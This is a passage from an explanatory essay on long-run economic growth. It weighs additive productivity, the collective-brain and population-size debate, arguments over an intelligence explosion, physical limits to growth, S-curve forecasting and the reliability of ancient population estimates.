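Horii offers a way to reconcile this with the long record of American income per person, which has grown about 1.6 percent a year since 1830. Statisticians calculate growth by comparing the quantities of goods from one year to the next, giving more weight to the goods on which people spend more. If the same number of new products appears every year, and each gets cheaper and sells more until people move on to newer ones, measured growth can stay at the same percentage forever. This is possible even though neither the number of products nor the output of any one of them grows exponentially. On this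 account, steady GDP growth results partly from how statisticians add up a changing set of goods.

### Why constant gains still require more researchers

Even if productivity has grown linearly, ideas have become harder to find, because the number of researchers has risen. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, concludes that φ in the idea production function is 0, which gives linear growth only if the number of researchers is constant. On Bloom's figures, that number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while Philippon's show productivity rising nearly fivefold. If the yearly gain in productivity stayed the same, each researcher's contribution to it fell to a twenty-third of what it was. Since 5^−2 is 1/25, this implies a φ of about −2, which is close to the estimate from Bloom's own calculation.

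Ideas have therefore become harder to find even by the additive standard, provided that spending is a fair guide to research effort. Callum Jones and his co-authors accept that their additive model, which describes the path of productivity, does not explain why so much more research was needed to stay on it.

### Breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930

The straight line has bent sharply at least once. The 2026 paper finds that the yearly gain in American productivity rose about three and a half times between the early 1930s and 1950. Philippon's earlier paper traces the pattern back to the sixteenth century. No productivity figures exist for most of that time, so he estimated them from British income per person up to 1930 and used American productivity afterwards. With productivity in 1930 set at 100, the results are:

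| Period | Average gain per year | Growth rate at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1650 | 0 | 0% |
| 1650–1830 | 0.1 | 0.35% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.46 | 0.9% |
| Since 1930 | 4.2 | 4.4% |

Philippon links the last two breaks to the technologies of the industrial revolutions, including electricity and the combustion engine. The break in 1650 came before the first industrial revolution. It may partly reflect longer working hours, which raise income without any improvement in technology, and he cannot separate their effect in his figures. The ninefold jump in 1930 is exaggerated because the series switches that year from Britain to the United States, where productivity was already rising faster.

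Philippon uses the 1930 break to argue against exponential growth. An exponential model implies that output per hour would now be twice as high if the United States had put electricity to full use twenty years earlier. The additive model implies it would be about 15 percent higher, which is easier to believe. The argument works against Romer's version, in which an early lead lasts forever, but not against semi-endogenous growth. In semi-endogenous growth, an early discovery leaves later researchers with harder problems, so the lead gradually shrinks.

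With these breaks, the additive account starts to resemble Hanson's series of growth modes, except that growth within each era is linear instead of exponential. Like Hanson's series, it can't forecast the next break. The additive model before 1930 did not predict the break that followed, and its predictions for the 1950s were far too low. Philippon suggests that the chance of a new break is at most about 1 percent in any year, but he bases this on only three breaks in nearly four centuries.

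## The view that capability belongs to a network of people and tools

The idea production function has terms for researchers and existing knowledge, but none for the laboratories, factories and power stations that researchers rely on. Some writers argue that capability belongs to the whole network of people and tools, and that human thinking is only one of many limits on its growth. If they are right, machines that think better than people would speed up progress far less than forecasts of a singularity assume.

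### Two meanings of intelligence

The writer Magnus Vinding set out this position in 2022 by separating two meanings of "intelligence". The first is individual cognitive ability, which is roughly what IQ tests measure. The second is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, such as sending a spaceship to the Moon. Nobody could do that by thinking alone, however clever they were, because it also takes factories, fuel and thousands of other people.

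Vinding then described two deliberately simple models at opposite ends of a spectrum. In the first, human thinking is by far the main bottleneck to growth. Once machines surpass people at enough mental tasks, an intelligence explosion follows and the economy doubles every few months or weeks. Vinding attributes roughly this view to Good and Vinge. In the second model, thinking is one of many bottlenecks, which also include energy and manufacturing equipment. Machines overtake people at one task after another over many decades, and growth continues at about its present pace. Vinding finds the second model more plausible. Hanson fits neither, since he expects explosive growth but thinks it would come from a whole economy of machines.

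The second model includes Kurzweil's feedback loop, since toolmakers have always used the best existing tools to make better ones, but it doesn't imply that the loop will cause an explosion. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 called Intel's combination of engineers and computers a self-improving superintelligence. Yet Intel's growth had slowed as the company got bigger. This is weak evidence, since a company's growth can also slow because it runs short of customers. Vinding's more general point is harder to dismiss. If a million times as many agents suddenly started working on better software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold them back.

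Vinding also argues from history. Human brains have barely changed in 20,000 years, and some groups back then may have had brains 15 to 20 percent larger than today's average. Their economies hardly grew, so the growth since then must have come from tools and culture. A second argument concerns computers, which have for decades been far better than any person at arithmetic and storing information, and which scientists use constantly. If thinking were the main bottleneck, growth should have sped up as computers took over more of it, but the growth rate of world output has fallen since the 1960s.

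The argument about brains shows that better brains did not cause the growth of the last 20,000 years, but better brains could still make a substantial difference. Similarly, if every farm in a valley has the same poor soil, the soil cannot explain why some harvests are larger than others, but better soil would still improve them all.

### How a small population can lose a skill

If capability belongs to a network, people cut off from it should become less capable even though their brains stay the same. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen.

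A group of N people all try to copy the most skilled person among them, such as the best maker of fishing nets. Most copies turn out worse than the original. Henrich uses α for the amount by which a typical copy falls short (this is not the α of Kremer's model) and β for how widely the copies vary. Now and then a learner does better than the teacher, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies that learner instead. On average, the best of N copies is better than a typical one by β × (0.577 + ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is a mathematical constant. Each generation, therefore,

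change in skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Copying errors pull skill down by the same amount however many learners there are. The second term pushes skill up, and it grows with N because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. Setting the change to zero gives the smallest group that can keep a skill alive:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If β is 1 and α is 8, only about one learner in 3,000 surpasses the teacher. With 4,000 learners, someone does so in about three generations out of four, but with 800 it happens in fewer than one out of four. The table compares this skill with two easier ones.

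| Skill | α | Learners needed to keep it | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | With 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.3 |
| Moderate | 7 | about 620 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| Hard | 8 | about 1,670 | +0.9 | −0.7 |

When the group shrinks, its members lose the hard skill but go on improving the other two.

Henrich's example is Tasmania, one of the isolated regions in Kremer's comparison. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Henrich puts N at about 800, after leaving out children and the old and allowing for the division of work between men and women. The Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from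 the last 3,500 years. Over the same period, Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer, as the model predicts for easier skills.

Henrich argues that the Tasmanians would have had a use for the missing tools in their climate. He compares them with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived on similar food in an even harsher climate. The Fuegians had bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn clothing, and their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven different tools to make. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

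Henrich's model and Kremer's both start from population size, but they differ greatly in how much extra people contribute. In Kremer's model, twice as many people make twice as many inventions, whereas in Henrich's, doubling the number of learners always adds the same amount, 0.69 × β, whether the group grows from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 4 billion to 8 billion. Henrich's model therefore gives much weaker support to the idea that growth accelerates, unless small gains in skill bring disproportionately large gains in output.

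### Evidence from islands and laboratories

Islands offer a fairly clean test, because the sea limits how many people can learn from each other. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing equipment of Pacific islanders around the time of early European contact. According to a column by science writer Matt Ridley, the study covered ten island groups and scored each tool by its number of working parts, so a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as 1 and a bamboo crab trap as 16. Larger populations had more kinds of tool and more complicated ones. Two earlier studies had found no such pattern, but they used societies on continents and had no figures for contact between neighbours.

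Ten cases are not many, and islands differ in other ways. Experimenters can address this by deciding who learns from whom. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* (Derex and Mesoudi, 2020) counts five experiments in which larger groups did better. In one of them, groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people watched demonstrations of how to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, then made their own. Tools were more likely to improve, and less likely to get worse, in larger groups. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) describes an experiment closer to the Tasmanian case, because it started with a generation of experts. When later participants had fewer people to learn from, their skill fell faster and ended up lower.

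In one experiment, having more people to copy did not help. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), people made and threw paper planes after learning from one, two or four earlier participants. Distances improved over the generations only when people had a single person to copy, and even then no more than when people practised alone. Derex and Mesoudi object that participants could not choose whom to learn from, since they had to spend a minute and a half on each demonstrator. The larger groups produced better planes, but the learners could not make use of them, possibly because they had too much to remember. A bigger network therefore seems to help only when its members can pick out the best examples.

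### The dispute over population size

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject both Henrich's model and the evidence for it. They object first that the model's result depends on everyone copying the best person. Population size makes no difference in their simulations when people copy the most common technique or learn only from a parent, and studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents.

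Henrich had partly anticipated this. In the original paper, a share p of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents, which multiplies the whole formula by p. Skill then changes more slowly, but the smallest group that can keep it stays the same size. This version assumes that children lose nothing, on average, when they copy their parents, which seems generous. A reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2016), argues that the studies of small societies show two stages of learning. Children learn from their parents first, and later from anyone they see doing better. Among the Aka of Central Africa, for example, people learn from great hunters.

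The objections about Tasmania are more damaging. Bone points are the only tools that Tasmanians are known to have given up, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and grinding the end to a point. Vaesen and colleagues list harder things that the Tasmanians went on making, including woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes (Henrich calls the canoes crude rafts). If a shrinking network loses its hardest skills first, the Tasmanians should have lost these before bone points. Many of the other tools on Henrich's list may never have existed in Tasmania, in which case their absence doesn't show that any skill was lost.

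Vaesen and colleagues also found eight field studies that tested population size alongside other possible influences. Six found no effect of population. In four of those six, only environmental risk, such as the danger of food running out, had an effect. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) likewise reports that, among hunter-gatherers, risk predicts the complexity of tools better than population density does. Henrich and his co-authors reply that these studies counted the wrong people, because the theory is about how many people share information, and hunter-gatherers often exchange ideas far beyond their own group. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because nobody has good figures for how many people shared ideas in a past society.

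The results support the view better among people who produce their own food. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) covered 40 farming and herding societies and found that larger populations had more tools, and more complex ones. But in the 2016 critique, Mark Collard and his co-authors point out that larger societies have more specialists, and that specialisation alone could explain such a result.

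Population size probably limits what some societies can do, but it is not the main influence everywhere. Vinding's argument depends only on similar brains achieving very different things in different surroundings, and the critics agree that they do. The influences the critics propose, risk and specialisation, also lie outside the individual brain.

### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich extend this reasoning from lost skills to new inventions. They call a society a collective brain, in which people are like neurons. They argue that most inventions come from luck, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas, so a society does not need heroic geniuses. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some touched a hot stove, but he recognised what he had found because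 he already knew about the rubber industry's problems. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Malthus and travelling among islands.

Henrich's formula also suggests how a society could invent more. It can connect more people, which raises N. Better teaching and writing reduce what people lose in copying, which lowers α. Tolerance of odd ideas increases variety, which raises β. These aims can conflict, because people who are all in touch may copy the same few people and become more alike. Muthukrishna and Henrich think real societies are still far from that point, and they cite evidence that large cities' share of patents exceeds their share of the population.

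Proponents of this view admit that much of their case rests on examples, which prove less than they might seem to. Simultaneous discoveries show that no single genius was essential, but many people had read Malthus and only two of them came up with natural selection, so individual ability could still be scarce. More importantly, Henrich's model assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities. It explains why equally able people achieve different things, but not what much more able minds would do with the same tools.

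### Chollet and the chimpanzee

Chollet, who argued that scientific progress has been linear, presented his own version of the network view in a 2017 essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Crivello quotes his summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet denies that general intelligence exists, because a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He believes that the environment is currently the bottleneck and that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilization. On this view, a better brain in the same surroundings would not achieve much more.

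This goes further than Vinding, who accepts that thinking is an important bottleneck. The claim that there is no general intelligence looks much weaker now that a single AI model can write programs, prove theorems and translate poetry. But such models acquired much of their ability by training on what people had written, which fits Chollet's idea that intelligence is stored in civilization. Their training also weakens his conclusion, because a machine that can absorb the written record starts with much of what he says a lone brain lacks.

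The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, responded the same year with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives almost supernatural control over the environment. The reply argues that this is a good description of how a human looks to a chimpanzee. It adds that Go-playing programs had recently improved very quickly without redesigning themselves, so rapid gains don't always need a feedback loop.

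Vinding considers the comparison with chimpanzees misleading. People differ from chimpanzees mainly in having language and building on each other's inventions, and a species can acquire these abilities only once. Even after humans acquired them, the results took many thousands of years to appear. The first humans had much the same potential as people today, but no culture that could teach them physics.

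He also uses chess to argue that there may be less room above human ability than people imagine. Beginners have a rating of about 300, the best human player has reached 2,882, and estimates put perfect play at around 3,600. On this scale, the best human is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. But a player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to win less than 2 percent of the available points, so this gap would still be overwhelming. Chess also has a limit, because nobody can do better than a perfect move, but there is no reason to think that research has a limit so close to human ability.

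### When machines do research

Vinding's argument from computers assumes that future machines will affect growth much as past ones did. But earlier computers replaced only narrow skills such as arithmetic, while people still chose the problem, wrote the program and decided what the answer meant. AI systems in 2026 also do a good deal of the work that was left to people.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 10 for calculation, 50 for other mental work and 40 for building equipment and running experiments. A computer that makes the calculation instant shortens the project to 90 days, which is barely noticeable. An AI system that also makes the other mental work instant shortens it to 40 days, two and a half times as fast as the original. AI could therefore have a much larger effect on research even though computers have had modest effects for decades.

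Vinding considered whether a few skills, such as programming and strategic planning, matter far more than the rest. He asked why surpassing people at those should speed up growth when surpassing them at arithmetic had not. One answer, illustrated by the imaginary project, is that arithmetic was only a small part of the work. But the project also supports his main point, because even when thinking takes no time, the other work still takes 40 days, and cleverer software helps only if it shortens them.

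The theory of the collective brain is less reassuring for Vinding than it first appears, because AI systems could join the network in enormous numbers and can pass on what they know with very little loss. Their weakness may be that copies of one model think alike. In Henrich's formula, where β measures the variety among learners, a thousand people with a β of 1 raise skill by 7.5 per generation, before copying losses. A billion AI learners with a tenth of that variety would raise it by only 2.1. But they would lose much less in copying, and their generations could last hours instead of decades. So the theory can explain why progress depends on a network, but it doesn't imply that the network will keep growing at its present speed.

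Vinding's second model does imply that, and it also predicts that growth should stay close to its existing trend even when machines surpass people at 80, 90 or 100 percent of mental abilities. If the model is right, AI should bring rapid progress mainly in subjects such as mathematics and software, where researchers need little besides thought and computers, so AI's successes in mathematics are compatible with both models. Research that depends on clinical trials, new materials or large machines should speed up much less. As thinking becomes abundant, chips, electricity and laboratory time should become the scarce resources.

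Such shortages could also occur in the first model, but machines would soon find ways around them. The time it takes to build a chip factory or test a new drug is therefore a better way to judge between the models than the speed of software development. If AI shortens those jobs as much as it has shortened programming, the second model will be wrong.

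## The view that growth levels off

Shortages of energy, chips and laboratory time can slow growth, but people have so far found ways around most of them. The laws of physics set limits that no invention will remove. Some writers conclude only that growth at today's percentage rate must eventually end, which is almost certainly true. Others add that growth was fastest around 1965 and will keep slowing, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

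### How long physics allows

World energy use has typically grown by 2 to 3 percent a year over the past century. At 2.3 percent, it rises tenfold every hundred years. In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Tom Murphy starts from the present 18 terawatts (18 trillion watts) and calculates how long this growth could continue.

| Energy use equals | Years from now |
|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | just over 400 |
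| The whole output of the Sun | 1,300 |
| The output of every star in the Milky Way | 2,400 |

The last row is impossible, because even light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Nuclear fusion would not remove the limit on Earth, since almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. If energy use kept growing at 2.3 percent a year, waste heat would bring the planet's surface to the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years. Even an energy source a thousand times as powerful as the Sun would delay the limit by only 300 years at that rate.

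Computing has physical limits too. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd describes an "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer that uses all the energy in its mass. It would perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, compared with about 10^10 for ordinary computers at the time. If processing power kept doubling every two years, ordinary computers would reach that limit in about 250 years. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman find that Moore's law could last at most 600 years, even for a civilisation that used everything it could ever reach in an expanding universe.

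Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017), an essay by Magnus Vinding, quotes a similar calculation by Hanson for the whole economy. If world output doubled every 15 years, 3,000 years would bring 200 doublings, or growth by a factor of 10^60. An economy that began with ten billion people could then support 10^70 people at today's standard of living. Our galaxy contains about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support one person. At 3 percent a year, closer to the present rate, the same growth would take about 4,700 years.

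Settling other planets would keep growth going, but at a falling percentage rate. A civilisation that spread in every direction at the speed of light would occupy a volume proportional to the cube of the time elapsed. After 1,000 years, that volume would be growing by only 0.3 percent a year.

Predictions of limits have a poor reputation, partly because of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that simulated population, industry, resources and pollution. Most of its scenarios ended in collapse before 2100. Murphy thinks it is too early to call them wrong, and expects growth in energy use to stop within decades as fossil fuels dwindle. That forecast depends on how quickly other energy sources can replace fossil fuels, which people have often misjudged. Vinding argues that the calculations about sunlight and computation are more reliable, because they depend on well-tested physics instead of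 estimates of how much food or oil remains.

These ceilings are so far away, however, that they are almost no help in predicting the next fifty years. Energy use could rise about 10,000-fold, or roughly 13 doublings, before waste heat matched the heat Earth receives from the Sun. At 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, 13 doublings would take 35 years, and at Hanson's two weeks per doubling, six months. Physics therefore limits how long explosive growth could last but doesn't rule it out.

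### Can value grow without energy or matter?

Output is measured in money, and people pay for many things that use few physical resources, such as counselling, legal advice and works of art. The energy needed to produce a dollar of output has also been falling by about 1 percent a year, so world output has grown by about 3 percent a year while energy use has grown by about 2 percent. If this decoupling could continue forever, the economy could keep growing after energy use levelled off.

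Murphy argues that economic growth can't continue indefinitely, for two reasons. First, efficiency has a maximum. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90 percent of their energy into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the best that physics allows. Second, physical goods can't keep getting cheaper relative to incomes. Suppose that they make up half the economy when their supply stops growing, and that total output keeps rising tenfold a century. Physical goods would be 5 percent of the economy after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. Food and fuel would eventually cost so little, compared with incomes, that one person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. Murphy concludes that necessities would always keep a substantial share of spending, and that this would stop growth.

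Murphy's argument about prices proves less than he wants it to, because measured growth weights each kind of good by its share of spending. If necessities always took a quarter of spending and their supply never grew, while everything else improved by 3 percent a year, measured output would still grow by 2.25 percent a year. Continued growth therefore depends on whether everything else can keep improving with a fixed supply of energy and matter.

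One objection to the view that growth levels off is that there are vastly more ways to arrange atoms than there are atoms. A Go board has more legal positions than the visible universe has atoms. Vinding replies that people pay for actual songs and films, not for the number of possible ones, and that sending even a digital file takes energy. This only partly answers the objection, because better recipes might keep making the same atoms more valuable, as oral rehydration therapy did with a few cheap ingredients. But in Hanson's calculation, the same atoms would have to become 10^60 times as valuable, and finding the recipes takes computing power, which is also limited. Growth at anything like today's rate is therefore very unlikely to last 5,000 years, although nobody can say how long it could last.

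### The case that growth has already peaked

Vinding's essay also argues that the fastest growth may be in the past. World output grew by 5.9 percent in 1965 but by about 3.5 percent in 2012, although the economy had doubled three times in between. In De Long's figures, growth had always been faster after three doublings before then. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay concludes cautiously that it would be overconfident to put the chance of higher future growth rates above 90 percent.

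Vinding adds in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that economists' long-range projections mostly show growth slowing further. He also notes that many machines have little efficiency left to gain, so more output will increasingly require more machines. But building more machines is also growth, and by Murphy's figures there is enough energy to run a great many of them.

Recent figures seem to support Vinding. According to the World Bank (2026), world output grew by 2.9 percent in 2025 and will grow by 2.5 percent in 2026. Its forecast of 2.8 percent for 2027 is still 0.4 points below the average of the 2010s. The World Bank had already projected an average of 2.5 percent for the 2020s, the lowest of any decade since the 1960s.

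ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports higher figures from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), 3.5 percent for 2025 and 3.1 percent for 2026. The IMF adjusts for a dollar buying more in poor countries, which gives more weight to fast-growing economies such as India's. On measures of this kind the decline looks much less steady, because growth fell sharply after the 1960s and then stayed level for forty years. O'Neill (2020) put average growth at 3.3 percent in the 1980s and 1990s and about 3.5 percent in the 2000s and 2010s, with China responsible for almost all of the improvement.

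The low figures for this decade also have causes unrelated to a ceiling. A pandemic cut output in 2020, and in 2026 war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz and raised the price of oil.

The historical comparison also has a weakness. Early doublings took centuries, and the estimates for those times are too rough to show whether growth slumped for sixty years. The present slowdown is unprecedented when measured in doublings, but Kremer's figures contain slow stretches between the decline of Rome and 1500 that lasted many more years.

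### A mirror-image forecast

To show what a peak would imply, Vinding sketched a model in which growth slows after 1965 the way it sped up before, so that the growth rate any number of doublings after the peak equals the rate that many doublings before it.

| Doublings from 1965 | Growth before the peak | Growth after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% (1952) | 4.4% (1980) |
| 2 | 3.8% (1931) | 4.0% (1997) |
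| 3 | 2.5% (1900) | 3.5% (2012) |
| 4 | 1.8% (1875) | 1.8% (forecast for 2037) |
| 5 | 1.0% (1830) | 1.0% (forecast for 2082) |
| 6 | 0.5% (1750) | 0.5% (forecast for 2162) |

The match was already poor when Vinding published it, as he admits in a note. The three doublings before 1965 took 65 years, but the next three took 47. Vinding suggests that poorer countries catching up with richer ones may have kept growth high for a while.

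The forecast has not done well since then either. A steady fall from 3.5 percent in 2012 to 1.8 percent in 2037 would have brought growth down to about 2.6 percent by 2026. The IMF's 3.1 percent is well above that, and its figure for 2025 is the same as Vinding's for 2012. The World Bank's 2.5 percent is closer, but sources that put growth that low today generally give about the same figure for 2012, so they show no clear decline.

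The model also doesn't predict a ceiling. In the early part of Vinding's series, each doubling of output roughly doubled the growth rate, which is hyperbolic growth with a B of 1. In the model, the slowdown mirrors this pattern, so each doubling halves the growth rate. Output then grows linearly, as in the additive account of productivity, by about $2.9 trillion a year in 1990 prices.

Yearly gains in world output rose from $1.4 trillion in 1997 to $2.1 trillion in 2012, the largest increase during any doubling so far. Vinding argues that people who lived through this rise may expect too much of the future, just as people in the 1960s expected flying cars by 2000. If growth had stayed at its 1960s rate, world output in 2017 would have been more than twice its actual size.

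### Fewer new workers and less catching up

Even if growth has slowed for good, a limit on technology may not be the cause. Output growth fell from just over 5 percent in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s. The halving of world population growth since 1968 alone accounts for about one percentage point of that fall, or nearly half. The Policy Center for the New South reports that ageing and slow workforce growth also explain half of the slowdown expected in the world's potential growth up to 2030.

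Catching up explains some of the rest of the slowdown. A country that is far behind can grow very fast by adopting technology that other countries already have, as Japan did after the Second World War and China did later, but its growth slows as the gap closes. Average growth in developing economies fell from 5.9 percent a year in the 2000s to 5.1 percent in the 2010s and 3.7 percent in the 2020s, according to the World Bank.

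Most of these countries still have things to copy, though. Fortune (2026) reports that a quarter of developing economies will end 2026 poorer than they were before the pandemic. Their growth has stalled far below the level rich countries have already reached, so the stall cannot be a sign that the world is near a ceiling. The Standard's *World Bank cuts global growth outlook* reports that Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, lists weaker investment, rising public debt and slower trade growth among the causes.

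This matters for forecasts because a shortage of workers, unlike a law of physics, can be reversed, perhaps quickly if machines could do people's work. World output does not show such a reversal yet. The IMF's outlook for October 2026 credits the AI boom with offsetting the damage from expensive oil and gas, which has kept growth near its earlier rate.

### Why a ceiling is hard to estimate

Modis takes a different route to the same conclusion. He fits S-curves to economic data and reads off the ceiling. A logistic curve follows the rule

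growth rate = k × (1 − y/M)

where M is the ceiling and k is the growth rate when y is still tiny. As y gets bigger, the growth rate falls in a straight line until it reaches zero at M. In principle, two measurements are enough to draw the line and find the ceiling.

Suppose a quantity grows by 3.0 percent a year when its size is 100, and by 2.8 percent when its size is 200. The growth rate has fallen by 0.2 points over 100 units. At that pace, it will fall by the remaining 2.8 points over another 1,400 units, so the ceiling is 1,600. The table shows how the ceiling changes if the second measurement is slightly different.

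| Growth rate at size 200 | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|
| 2.6% | 850 |
| 2.7% | 1,100 |
| 2.8% | 1,600 |
| 2.9% | 3,100 |
| 3.0% | none |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point can nearly double the estimate, and the IMF's and the World Bank's figures for growth in 2026 differ by six tenths of a point. A recession or a boom pushes growth in the same direction for several years, which limits how much additional measurements help.

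Vinding's figures for the world economy give equally unstable results. A line through 1965 and 2012 puts the ceiling at about $164 trillion in 1990 prices. If the line starts in 1980 instead, the ceiling is $282 trillion. If it starts in 1965 but uses the 2.5 percent growth that some sources report for 2012, the ceiling is $118 trillion.

Modis acknowledges that an S-curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential when an economy is at an early stage. In *Long-term GDP forecasts and the prospects for growth* (2013), he calculates that an exponential curve is 25 percent above the matching S-curve once the S-curve has covered a fifth of the distance to its ceiling, and he considers the two impossible to confuse at that point. China and India had not reached it, so their ceilings had to be at least five times their current income per person. In his 2012 chapter, Modis had set the threshold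 at 15 percent, which would make the minimum seven times. He set the maximum at ten times because he considered a process less than a tenth complete to be as vulnerable as a seedling that a rabbit might eat. This analogy gives no reason why an economy could not grow a hundredfold.

Modis was more confident about the United States, where his curves closely followed eighty years of data. His curve for income per person in current dollars levelled off at about $64,000, with growth slowing to 1.1 percent a year by 2020. Average output per American passed $64,000 around 2019 and was above $85,000 by 2024. Inflation explains part of the gap. It has no natural ceiling, though Modis believed it did and forecast a period of falling prices.

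The fit to inflation-adjusted income has held up better. Its ceiling is about $83,000 per person in 2005 prices, which the United States has not reached. But it implies that income per person would be growing by only about 1.1 percent a year by 2025. The IMF expects total American output to grow by 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027, with the population growing by less than 1 percent, so output per person would grow faster than the fit implies.

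Even people experienced with the method make such errors. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) quotes Modis's remark that he has probably carried out "the greatest number of logistic fits" of anyone. Yet he concluded from an S-curve that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population, and that outside the United States and the European Union it would level off at 33 percent for some time. By the mid-2020s, more than 90 percent of Americans and about two thirds of the world's people were online, many of them on smartphones, which had barely existed when he fitted the curve.

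## Does the historical record show steady acceleration or a single break?

Economists cannot tell an S-curve from an exponential using recent figures, so they have looked for a clearer pattern in the distant past. Growth may have sped up gradually over ten thousand years, in which case the Industrial Revolution was part of a long acceleration that may resume. Or growth may have stayed slow until a break around 1700 or 1800, in which case the speed-up may have been a one-off. Figures from before 1500 are too poor to show which happened.

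### Where ancient population figures come from

*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry, 2023) describes three ways to estimate past populations. Geneticists can date mutations in living people to work out when the population expanded. Archaeologists can count bones, tools and pots, assuming that more people leave more remains. Neither method is reliable enough to give world totals over thousands of years, so nearly every published series comes from the third method, educated guesswork. Open Philanthropy, the funder that published Roodman's work, points out that ancient China and Rome held censuses. Most of the world has no such records.

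The most widely used guesses of past population are in the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. For the time before 10,000 BCE, they reasoned partly from how densely gorillas live today, and they joked that they had occasionally pulled a figure out of the sky. They also relied heavily on estimates that were already decades old. Kremer took most of his figures from the atlas, and De Long took his population figures from Kremer. The economic historian Angus Maddison used the atlas to fill gaps in his own data, and a Dutch database called HYDE is almost identical to it for early dates. Because these series share a source, their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right.

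An independent series might be no better. Newberry reports that one reviewer graded the economist Colin Clark's population estimates from A to D and gave most of them a D, meaning that Clark had assumed a growth rate instead of using evidence from the place and time. Anyone who tests a theory of growth on those estimates may just recover the growth rate he assumed.

Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, describes the pre-1500 figures in McEvedy and Jones's atlas as little more than guesses for most countries. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, so the figures are a poor test of how population and the economy affect each other. The Long Now Foundation notes that leading development economists, including Galor, rely heavily on the atlas.

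Kremer's series, as Charles Jones lists it, has only nine figures for the ten thousand years up to the year 1. The growth rates in the last column are calculated from those figures.

| Period | People at start (millions) | People at end (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 | 5 | 0.004% |
| 5000–4000 BCE | 5 | 7 | 0.034% |
| 4000–3000 BCE | 7 | 14 | 0.069% |
| 3000–2000 BCE | 14 | 27 | 0.066% |
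| 2000–1000 BCE | 27 | 50 | 0.062% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 | 170 | 0.12% |
| 1–1000 | 170 | 265 | 0.044% |
| 1000–1200 | 265 | 360 | 0.15% |

Population growth jumped after 5000 BCE, when farming was spreading. After that the pattern is unclear. Between 4000 and 1000 BCE the population grew sevenfold, but its growth rate hardly changed. In the first millennium CE, growth was much slower than in the millennium before, although there were more than three times as many people.

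### Garfinkel's reanalysis

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reviewed this evidence and found very little support for hyperbolic growth before the modern era. He reports that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier, and that paragraph supplies most of the table.

Garfinkel also objected to Kremer's regression, which had found that the population growth rate rises in proportion to population. Suppose the population had not grown at all before 1700 and had grown by a steady 2 percent a year ever since. A regression over the whole period would still give a B above 0, even though growth never accelerated gradually, because every small population would have zero growth and every large one 2 percent. Kremer's data run to 1990, so if Garfinkel is right, his result shows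 only that growth is faster now than it used to be, which nobody disputes.

A fairer test uses only the earlier figures. Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population estimates starting in 10,000 BCE and added later dates one at a time. Until the data reached about 1750, B was not significantly different from 0, the value for exponential growth, though it was significantly below 1. With data up to 1700, the plausible range for B was roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

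When Garfinkel gave longer intervals more weight, B came out above 0 for most of the period. But this result depended mainly on the first interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, because growth in that row of the table is about a tenth of the rate in most of the others. Without that interval, B was again indistinguishable from 0 until roughly the Industrial Revolution. This does not show that early growth was exponential, because the test could easily miss a B of 0.5 with so few figures and such rough ones.

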